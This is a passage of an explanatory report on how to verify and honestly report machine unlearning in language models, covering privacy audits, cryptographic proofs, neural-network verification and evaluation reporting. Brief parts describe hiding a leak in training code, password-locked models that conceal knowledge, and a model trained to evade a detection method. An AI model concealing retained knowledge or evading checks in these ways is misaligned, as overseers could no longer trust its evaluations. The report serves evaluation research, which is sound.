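Passing the audit means much less, since a weak audit also gives a low bound. For one version of noisy fine-tuning, the lower bound stayed near zero even when the researchers set the certificate's ε to 100,000, a value that guarantees practically nothing. The method may work far better than its proof guarantees, but this audit can't show that, because it could never have found a large ε. Each test involved guessing which three of six batches had been chosen, out of 20 possible combinations, and the researchers ran it 100 times. By their formula, even 100 correct guesses would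 have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. Their main analysis also assumes that δ is zero, whereas Gaussian noise can provide a certificate only when δ is above zero.

A guarantee is harder to verify when the developer is dishonest. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that an audit cannot verify a privacy guarantee if it only runs a training program and examines the results. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the developer can hide a leak in the training program, much as Goldwasser and colleagues hid behaviours in classifiers.

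Their alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Before any deletion request arrives, the developer publishes an encrypted commitment to every training example, so it can't swap examples later. After a request, the developer finds new weights for the remaining examples and proves that the slope of their loss at those weights is no larger than a small value Δ. The developer and the verifier then generate the noise together, so the developer can't choose it.

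Checking the slope is enough because the loss is strongly convex. If its curvature is at least λ, any weights with a slope of at most Δ lie within Δ/λ of the single lowest point. The developer's weights and those from retraining are therefore at most 2Δ/λ apart, regardless of how the developer found its weights, and the verifier knows how much noise will hide that difference. The check uses each remaining example once and does not repeat the training.

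Bell and colleagues timed a similar proof for private training, though not for unlearning. For logistic regression on 60,000 small images of digits, the proof took about three hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours for an earlier method. Training took less than 20 seconds. Checking one example took about 0.2 milliseconds per weight. If the time grew at that rate, checking each training example would take more than two days for a model with a billion weights. Language models don't have a convex loss in any case.

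Even a valid proof of this kind covers only what the developer committed to. It shows that the named examples played no part in producing the new weights, but it can't rule out that another example repeats the fact, or show that the company's service uses the new weights.

Judging a provider by its model's answers is no substitute for proof of removal. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) reports that image classifiers passed such checks about 97 per cent of the time while their internal representations of the supposedly removed data remained intact. Some proposals for auditing language models keep the original model in use. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), the provider compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each answer, as evidence that the deletion changed something. But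 the proposed service still drafts its answers with the original model, and rejects a draft when the unlearned model gives it a much lower probability. This suppresses the data rather than removing it, because the original weights remain on the provider's servers and anyone who steals them also gets the deleted data.

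## Can a trained language model itself be formally verified?

Someone who has only the finished weights, such as a company that has downloaded a model and wants to know whether the model can output the name of Ana Keller's employer, may be unable to get a certificate about the deletion procedure. Formal verification would instead prove something about the weights themselves. A program called a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have. It proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer, often because it ran out of time.

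In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample to a property, and showing that none can exist proves the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

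The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the intervals don't capture that the two units share their inputs. It doesn't refute the property either, because no input makes both ReLUs equal to 1.

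The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU is zero and the first is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the same argument works with the units swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and bounds each part again.

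Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. When *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*d*) is at most (*d* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*d*) is at most (−*d* + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *d*, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 1. A method called CROWN writes its bounds as linear functions of the network's inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel in the same way. The bounds are still somewhat loose. When *x*₁ = *x*₂, the output is 0 but the bound is 1, and later layers can magnify such gaps.

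Interval bounds get worse much faster as layers are added. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds so that two graphics processors could share the work. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, and by up to 792 for a six-layer one.

A ReLU is undecided if its input could be positive or negative. Splitting on it means checking each possibility separately, which can double the number of cases, so *k* undecided units can lead to up to 2ᵏ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers reduce the number by using connections between units, as in the example, where one split settled both. But the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

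### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers can do better in practice than worst-case results suggest. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three competing tools solved all 186 verification problems for a set of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

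The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with one graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. In the main track, the time limit ranged from 20 seconds per question for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Many questions concerned robustness, such as whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Others concerned whether predictions about a power grid stay within physical limits, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable.

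The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned two tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the share is 91 per cent. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
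| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The difficulty of verifying a network doesn't depend on size alone. A question about a large network can be easy if only a few pixels are allowed to change, and some of the VGG-16 questions involve a single pixel.

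The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. Their designers made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one. They also removed questions that a basic method could answer and questions with known counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN would succeed on more than 61.5 per cent of ordinary questions about these networks. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 questions. However, without the known counterexamples, this benchmark can hardly detect false claims of proof, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. A separate set of image generators, with up to 68 million parameters, includes some transformers, but only five input numbers vary.

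A Llama model with eight billion parameters is 58 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 100,000 times the size of the largest of these vision transformers. It also runs once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a 20-token answer must cover 20 runs. Memory is another problem. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, calculating bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 27 gigabytes for a network whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed.

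Even a verdict of "proved" requires some trust in the verifier. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that an independent program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, as Dijkstra's proof about halving did, but real networks round their numbers.

### From regions of inputs to prompts

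Verifiers work well with continuous regions, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph, but prompts are separate points. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and many lists between the embeddings of "employer" and "boss" don't correspond to any text. A region wide enough to contain both words also contains these lists, so a verifier may find a counterexample that an attacker couldn't produce by typing. An attacker with the model's weights could still feed it in directly.

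One compromise, used for the sentence classifiers in the competition, is to verify the classifier but not the much larger model that computes the embeddings it takes as input. The designers took several rewordings of a sentence, computed an embedding for each and found the smallest box containing them all. The verifier then checked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers all those rewordings and any others whose embeddings fall inside the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

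Listing the prompts one by one avoids this problem, but there are far too many of them to check.

### Defining "reveals this fact"

A verifier also needs an exact property. "The reply never contains the word Norvane" is exact, but it allows a reply that describes Ana Keller's employer as "the firm that runs the Pier Street laboratory". It also forbids harmless replies, and almost every model violates it, because a user can ask the model to repeat the word.

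The claim that no prompt produces the removed data can be false even for a model that never saw the data, and excluding prompts that contain it doesn't solve this. Suppose the removed data is the code 482915. Any model that can add, including one retrained without the code, will still write it when asked for 482914 plus 1. In a test, the evaluator can choose prompts without knowing the code, but a claim about every prompt also covers those that supply it indirectly.

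A developer could instead attach a second network, a judge that scores whether a reply reveals the fact, and verify the two together. The proof would then show that no reply gets a high score, which rules out a leak only if the scores are accurate. The judge that Gupta and colleagues used was unreliable.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes harmful prompts as regions of a model's internal representations, which avoids having to judge text. It then tries to verify that classifiers meant to catch such prompts do so throughout those regions. In the probabilistic version, changing the threshold raised coverage from 55 to 100 per cent for a classifier based on BERT, but coverage for one based on Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 80 per cent. The method also finds regions where a classifier fails, without having to construct a prompt. These regions are useful as a warning, but someone would still have to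 show that a real prompt leads to them.

A better property is that recovery stays below a small tolerance for every prompt. Getting the model to repeat a word or add 1 then no longer counts as recovery, because the retrained model can do it as well as the unlearned one. The competition's new format for stating properties can describe several networks at once, so a developer could use it to write this comparison for small networks. The property could also require the two models to give nearly the same probability to every reply, so that no one has to decide which replies reveal the fact.

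But checking this property requires a retrained model, and a developer who has one can release it instead. The property may also be too strict, because a genuine deletion could fail a comparison with a single retrained model. Certified unlearning avoids the second problem by comparing distributions of models.

More computing power would help with the size of the model. It would not make it feasible to list every prompt, though better methods might cover many prompts at once. Unlimited computing power would remove both obstacles, but it would also make it easy to retrain the model without particular documents, so nobody would need to verify that their influence had gone. Anyone who wants the knowledge itself removed would still need a rule for deciding which of the model's possible replies tell a reader where Ana Keller works, even if every reply could be calculated.

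A proof about all prompts would also not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model. To cover that attacker, the verifier would have to consider changes to the weights too, and again compare the result with the retrained model, because fine-tuning could teach that model the fact as well.

### Tighter bounds for transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than simpler networks partly because attention, the operation that lets each token use information from others, multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the prompt. Suppose *x* and *y* each lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier needs a flat surface that is never below their product. The surfaces *x* and *y* both work, because multiplying either number by the other can't increase it. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the product is 0, so the surface *y* is exact but the surface *x* is too high by 1.

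The leading earlier method always used the same one of these surfaces. Taking the smaller of the two at every point is tighter, but the result is no longer flat, and carrying both surfaces through every layer would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite the combined bound using a ReLU. In this example,

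min(*x*, *y*) = *x* − ReLU(*x* − *y*).

They can then use the many methods that already exist for bounding ReLUs.

They tried this on 1,400 questions about ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including the compact language model TinyBERT. Their bounds were more precise than the earlier method's on most of the questions, but took longer to compute. A proof here shows that the classification stays the same when the embeddings of selected words move by a small distance. Liu and colleagues still say transformer verification is at "a very early stage". *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is about tighter bounds for softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1.

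None of these methods verifies a chat model's answers. Tighter bounds would let these methods handle larger models and regions, but the developer would still have to state what an answer must not reveal.

### Checking a smaller domain completely

Given one prompt and a limit on answer length, a program can list every possible answer and its probability. It takes each possible first token, then each possible second token, and so on, multiplying the token probabilities. This is a simple form of model checking, which examines every state that a system can reach.

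The program can stop early and still give a guarantee. If the answers it has followed have a total probability of 99 per cent and none names Norvane, the chance of a leak for that prompt is at most 1 per cent. An evaluator who sampled answers instead would need about 300 without the name to set the same limit, and would have only 95 per cent confidence in it.

The computation needed depends on how many tokens are plausible at each step. If there are ten, there are 100,000 possible five-token answers and 10²⁰ possible 20-token answers. A low top-p setting rules out most of these, but the guarantee then holds only for a service that keeps that setting. The guarantee also doesn't cover other prompts.

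Agarwal and colleagues propose analysing an automaton in place of the model. The automaton could cover many prompts at once, because different texts can lead to the same state. They express attention as a pair of running totals that the machine updates with each token. They then fill a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, and look for a small number of states that approximately reproduce the table.

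The table soon becomes too large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, it has about 10¹⁸ entries. The running totals also depend on the last token, which isn't available until the machine has read the whole text. Even for the one-layer transformer in the construction, the machine would need a separate pair of totals for each possible last token, or 32,000 pairs.

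### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

A researcher who knows how a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof. Suppose a model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs would establish its exact accuracy. But if the model works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check the attention for each of the roughly 4,000 pairs of numbers and the copying for each number. The proof must also bound how much the rest of the network could disturb the answer.

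*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general method in which the researcher turns an explanation of how the model works into a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this approach on one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Better explanations gave shorter proofs and higher guaranteed minimums, although they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying.

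Their main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. The explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, so the proof must assume the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. These worst-case assumptions add up until the guarantee is weak. The models also lacked some standard parts of a language model, including the layers between attention steps that process each token separately.

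The unexplained part of the weights is an even bigger problem for proofs about removed data. A proof that a model finds the largest number can focus on the mechanism that finds it, but a proof that a model can't reveal Ana Keller's employer has to rule out every mechanism that might, including any in the unexplained part. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Such estimates could make the method practical for larger models, but they would not rule out a leak that only a few prompts trigger.

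Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a different approach and study much larger models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They try to prove that an attention head, one of the units that determine which tokens the model draws on, behaves the same way when the embeddings of a prompt change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect a repeated name. At the smallest change tested, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence.

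The largest permitted change was only about 7 per cent of the change needed to replace one token with its nearest neighbour, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt that a user could type. The guarantee also concerns where a head attends, which doesn't determine what the model will write.

On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41 per cent of cases, although a search for violations found none in 91 per cent. Each sample took about 45 minutes. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, instead of using the looser limit they had proved. They found no violations in 450 combinations of sample and size of change. This supports the estimate, but those certificates still depend partly on testing.

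*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make it easier to verify. At the scale of GPT-2, it substitutes a short program for one mechanism, a "quote circuit" with three connections. It then adjusts the model under a constraint meant to prevent new routes around the program. The resulting proofs cover 1,280 fixed prompts and show, among other things, that the circuit matches the program and that each connection is necessary. The paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

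### Would better provers be enough?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want developers to prove that a system meets a formal safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world in which it acts. They expect AI to do much of the proving. A powerful AI could search for long proofs, and a short program that people understand could check them, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found them.

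The competition gives this view some support. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier over two months, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers penalised none of its answers there. This shows that AI can help build good verifiers, but it is weak evidence that the same methods will work for networks thousands of times larger.

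The claim that removed data is unrecoverable also seems better suited to proof than, for example, the claim that a robot is safe. The weights, the prompt and the reply are all mathematical objects, so the verifier does not need to model friction or human behaviour.

A sceptic can reply that a proof covers only its specification, and that what a model's output reveals depends on what the reader knows. The output "She takes the tram to Pier Street" reveals Ana Keller's employer only to someone who knows who runs the laboratory there. A formal definition would have to state what readers already know and which inferences they can make, and a faster prover doesn't supply that information. A prover also can't prove a false property. Attackers have already recovered information from many unlearned models, so even a perfect verifier would often return a counterexample.

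Supporters can answer that developers should design systems to be easier to prove things about, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. For example, a developer could keep personal records in a database outside the model and train the model without them. Deleting a record would then be an ordinary database operation, and the proof would only have to show that the service no longer reads it from anywhere. This works for records the developer can identify before training, but a model already trained on Ana Keller's documents would still need retraining or unlearning.

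## How should an evaluator report a negative result?

Most developers who use unlearning have only test results as evidence that it worked, and these are easy to overstate. Suppose the developer has fixed the leak that appeared when questions about Ana Keller's employer were translated. Two outside testers try again and extract nothing that they could not also get from the retrained model. The developer then announces, "We have permanently deleted Ana Keller's employer from our model, and nobody can recover it."

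The testers tried a list of strategies on one version of the model, but the announcement covers every strategy and every later version. The announcement is also false, because the model will still usually name Norvane if someone asks where she works and then who employs the staff there.

A supportable conclusion needs the parts listed below. The entries continue the invented example, in which the testers, unlike most real evaluators, have a retrained model.

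| Part | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Removed material | 31 documents stating that Ana Keller works for Norvane |
| Model version | Build 4.1, with a checksum of the weights file |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Sends prompts and reads replies, with the output filter off; knows her name but not her employer |
| Strategies | Direct questions, rewordings, seven languages, role play, two-step questions, and a second model that rewrites failed prompts |
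| Queries and compute | 60,000 prompts; 200 hours on one graphics processor |
| Testers and time | Two people from outside the company; 15 working days in September 2026 |
| Baseline | The same prompts and the same searches on one retrained model |
| Positive controls | The tests caught 16 of 20 models that still held a deleted fact |
| Statistical limit | Recovery of at most 0.5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, for direct questions drawn at random from 20,000 wordings |
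| Strategies not tried | Fine-tuning, activation classifiers, conversations of more than ten turns |
| Grounds for reopening | A change to the weights or the service, a new kind of attack that works on similar models, or a credible report of a leak |

To get the statistical limit, the testers drew 3,000 wordings and tried each on both models. The unlearned model named Norvane 31 times and the retrained model 29 times, a difference of 0.07 percentage points. Adding the margin for chance, 1.645 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000) or about 0.42 points, gives a limit of about 0.5 points. If neither model had ever named Norvane, the limit would have been 0.1 points (the 3/*n* rule).

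The developer could then publish this instead:

> In September 2026, two outside testers spent 15 days prompting build 4.1 to try to find out Ana Keller's employer. They found no strategy that worked more often on build 4.1 than on a model retrained without the 31 deleted documents, apart from differences that chance can explain. For direct questions, the difference in success rate is at most 0.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence). Both models reveal her employer to someone who asks where she works and then who employs the staff there. The testers did not fine-tune the model or examine its activations.

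If the testers did what they describe, this establishes that:

- the listed strategies, with that budget, recovered nothing detectable from build 4.1;
- recovery through direct questions like the ones tested is rare, if it happens at all;
- the model still reveals her employer through documents that nobody deleted.

It does not establish that:

- the weights no longer hold the deleted fact;
- a different kind of prompt or a longer search would fail;
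- someone with the weights would fail;
- the rest of the service, such as its search index, holds no copy;
- build 4.2 will behave in the same way.

The baseline is often a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or the tested model's success rate on similar facts it never saw. The evaluator should name the stand-in, because a poor one can make recovery look smaller or larger than it is.

### Details that evaluators leave out

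In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form for reporting the context of an evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. On the form, auditors give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each choice. They also list "obsolescence criteria", which are changes, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the model, after which readers should no longer rely on the findings. These criteria correspond to the last row of the table.

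They then scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published from 2023 to 2025, giving each part of the form 0, 1 or 2. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Thirteen of the 20 reports contained nothing about access, and none described it fully. This is a serious gap for a negative result, because a reader who doesn't know whether the testers had the weights can't tell which attackers the result covers. The scores measure only how much the reports disclose, so an evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for review.

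Academic papers have the same problem as company reports. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models. Only 18.4 per cent of those they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Of the full papers on models that can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2 per cent stated whether this feature was on. They estimate that about half of the abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

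Those papers mostly measure what models can do in fields such as medicine and law, where a weak test understates a model's ability. In an unlearning evaluation, a weak test makes the removal look more successful than it is, so the developer has less reason to complain. Small weaknesses can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine test settings each reduce a model's performance by 10 per cent, and their effects multiply, only 39 per cent is left. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so the figure is only an illustration.

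When a second language model writes the attacks, as in the TOFU study by Gupta and colleagues, the evaluator should also report that model's version. A newer model may write better attacks, which is another reason to put a date on the result.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and to keep full logs alongside the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. It also advises having people check a representative sample of the scores when a language model scores the answers.

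Even a checksum of the weights doesn't fully identify the system tested. According to the network's guide, two providers can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance if one stores the weights with fewer bits. This could matter especially for unlearning, since rounding the weights may undo a small change to them. Providers also process requests in batches, which can make replies vary even at a temperature of zero.

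The guide recommends splitting the test questions into three sets, as does the UK AI Security Institute's protocol. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. For unlearning, the split helps keep evaluators from mistaking answers supplied by a tuned prompt for answers recovered from the model. Evaluators must still report a genuine leak found during tuning, even if the final questions produce none.

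The final set can also be very small. If a developer removed 40 facts and the testers keep ten for the final test, finding no leaks shows only that at most 26 per cent of similar facts would leak, with 95 per cent confidence. According to the guide, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

### Would the tests have found it?

A negative result means little if the tests would have missed information that was there. An evaluator can check this by running the same tests on positive controls, which are models known to retain the information. The detection rate is the share of these models in which the tests find it. The evaluator can also run the tests on never-trained controls, which are models that were never trained on the removed data, to measure how often the tests seem to recover something that isn't there. This is the false-alarm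 rate.

The original model can serve as a positive control, but it is too easy a test because a direct question is usually enough to extract the fact. A better control still contains the fact but doesn't reveal it when asked directly. A developer could train one model to refuse questions about the fact and another to answer them only when the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can confirm that the second model still contains the fact. The testers shouldn't know which models are the controls, or they may search those harder.

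Suppose the detection rate is 80 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, and before the tests the evaluator thinks the information is as likely to remain as to be gone. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 would still hold the information, and 100 of those would get a negative result. Of the 500 that no longer hold it, 475 would get a negative result. So 100 of the 575 models with a negative result, or about 17 per cent, would still hold the information.

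In general, if *p* is the chance before the tests that the information remains, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With *f* at 5 per cent, this gives the following results.

| Chance before the tests | *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
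| 80% | 68% | 46% | 17% |

Even odds may be too generous to the developer. Researchers have recovered information from many unlearned models, in some cases after the developers' own tests had found little or nothing. An evaluator who starts with an 80 per cent probability that the data is recoverable would still put it at 46 per cent after a negative result with the same tests. Since people will disagree about the starting probability, the evaluator should publish the tests' detection and false-alarm rates so that readers can redo the calculation with their own.

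The detection rate is an estimate. Catching 16 of 20 controls gives 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower limit on the true rate is only about 60 per cent. If the true rate were 60 per cent, the chance that the information remains after a negative result would be 30 per cent instead of 17, starting from even odds. Even catching all 20 would give a lower limit of 86 per cent. These limits also depend on the controls being independent, so 20 copies of one model with slightly different training would provide much weaker evidence than 20 separately built models.

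The detection rate holds only for the kinds of retention in the controls. Suppose the tests caught all 12 controls that refused to answer, but only four of the eight that had passwords. The overall rate of 80 per cent then depends on the evaluator's mix of controls. If the unlearned model holds its information much as the password models do, the detection rate is 50 per cent and the remaining chance is 34 per cent.

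The unlearned model may also hold the information in a form that none of the controls has and that the tests never detect. In that case, a negative result raises the chance that the information remains from 50 to 51 per cent, because a clean model might have set off a false alarm. For example, Dingeto's method gave only a baseline reading for a model that was trained to evade it and still had the knowledge.

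Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that finding no failures in a finite test set is not evidence of absence unless the evaluator can justify the population, the sampling and the assumptions about use. That is right for claims about how often a product will fail, but a little too strong for the question of whether information remains in a model. If a test's detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers the chance that the information remains, and positive controls can show roughly by how much.

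The statistical limit in the template can't serve the same purpose, because it covers only how often the tested kind of prompt reveals the fact. A model that reveals the fact only when given a password could pass that test with a leak rate of zero.

### What official texts ask for

European privacy regulators do not expect a company to rule out every conceivable attack. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which represents them at EU level, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting someone's data directly from the model, or obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. The relevant factors include the cost and time involved, the available technology, other information people may have, and the setting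 in which the company releases the model.

This amounts to a legal threat model. The board accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model open to the public and one that only employees can use. It also wants regulators to consider new technology and people who gain access unintentionally. This is one reason for an evaluator to date a negative result and state what would require reassessing it.

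If a model withstands the leading current attacks, the board counts this as evidence about those attacks only. Ideally, the company's records should include the threat model, the results, and who tested the model, when, how and how extensively. If a regulator can't confirm from the evidence that the measures to anonymise the model were effective, it can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

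The EDPB's standard is stricter than zero recovery in two respects. It applies to every person whose data the company used, so a low average is not enough. If a model reveals one person's address every time and never reveals those of 399 others, the average leak rate is only 0.25 per cent. The standard also makes no allowance for what a retrained model would reveal. The document that places Ana Keller at Pier Street is still in the training data, and the model can still disclose what it says about her. An evaluator should therefore report the raw leak rates as well as the difference from the baseline. The opinion is about whether a model is anonymous, which is broader than whether a developer has carried out one deletion request.

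For dangerous knowledge, the relevant European text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for models that could do harm on a large scale. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to start on 2 August 2026.

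According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Elicitation methods include prompt engineering, extra computation at the time of use, tools and fine-tuning. If likely attackers can fine-tune a model, a negative result from prompts alone would not meet this standard.

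Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, unless they have already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, including activations, token scores, and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. This access would let evaluators test an unlearned model's weights without an output filter.

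The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It covers the mechanics of automated testing in detail, but not adversarial testing of safeguards or how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows all its advice on records still has no guidance on what a negative unlearning result means.

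### Are fixed benchmarks enough in practice?

A developer might reply that all of this is too expensive and argue, with some reason, that a fixed benchmark is good enough. A fixed list of questions lets people compare methods on equal terms, takes little enough work to repeat for every new build, and stops an evaluator from choosing the questions after seeing the answers. If the concern is that ordinary users might come across a fact by accident, a benchmark drawn from their real questions roughly measures that risk.

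Lizzo and Heck consider this view and answer that it supports only a claim about the benchmark. They want evaluators to say which of three levels they have tested:

- forgetting on the original examples and questions;
- forgetting when the wording, language, script or medium changes but the meaning does not;
- resistance to deliberate attacks, including extraction and retraining.

The levels are a useful shorthand, but they leave out the budget. One evaluator could claim the third level after ten hand-written prompts and another after ten thousand optimised ones. The levels also don't include a baseline, so an attack on the third level could succeed by supplying the removed information itself instead of recovering it from the model.

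Their evidence refutes the claim that passing a fixed benchmark guarantees privacy. But their main results come from one unlearning method and invented facts, so they can't show how often wider tests would change a developer's decision. The comparison by Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya is more relevant to that question, because RMU and SimNPO looked almost equally good when tested with plain questions on a Llama model but performed very differently under attack.

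Feng and colleagues show that even the answer format can change the ranking of methods. They ask evaluators to inject as little information as possible and to test the model in the ways people will use it. To do the second, they recommend publishing a table of leakage by format instead of a single score.

The researchers tested the original Zephyr-7B and versions treated with RMU and NPO on the first 100 questions from each of three WMDP subjects. For each question, they searched for a string of tokens that would produce the right answer, and counted a success if the string was short enough. Both unlearning methods lowered the success rate slightly when the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, and a lot when it had to be the most probable of all possible tokens. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO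 tended to raise it above the original model's.

An evaluator who published only the second of these results would have made NPO look like a success. The experiment shows that "we tested the forget-set questions" is too vague to support much. It doesn't show that NPO taught the model anything, since the search itself can supply information.

A fixed benchmark is a sensible check to run on every build, and a failure is a good reason to stop. To support a claim about attackers, it needs to be part of a wider test. Similarly, the EU code generally calls for at least state-of-the-art methods for assessing systemic risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule that risk out, which a fixed list of questions can't do.

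### Which decisions can a negative result support?

Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and write about AI products that act through tools, recommend starting with the decision. The evaluator states what someone proposes to do, what would have to be true for that to be acceptable, and whether the evidence supports it, partly supports it, does not support it, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. Their form has 13 sections, and "not assessed" and "insufficient evidence" are acceptable entries. It ends with a short summary, which for Ana Keller's case might read:

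> The tests partly support the claim that customers cannot recover the deleted documents from build 4.1 through the chat service. They do not establish that someone with the weights would fail to recover them. The company should keep the service running but not publish the weights, and it should test again after any change to the model or the service.

They describe the form as a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that it makes evaluators narrow their claims or leads to better decisions, and they warn that companies could fill it in just for show.

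A negative result is good enough for choosing between two unlearning methods if the evaluator ran the same tests on both with the same budget. It can also support keeping a model in service when a leak would do limited harm and the developer can still withdraw the model, limit queries and watch for new attacks.

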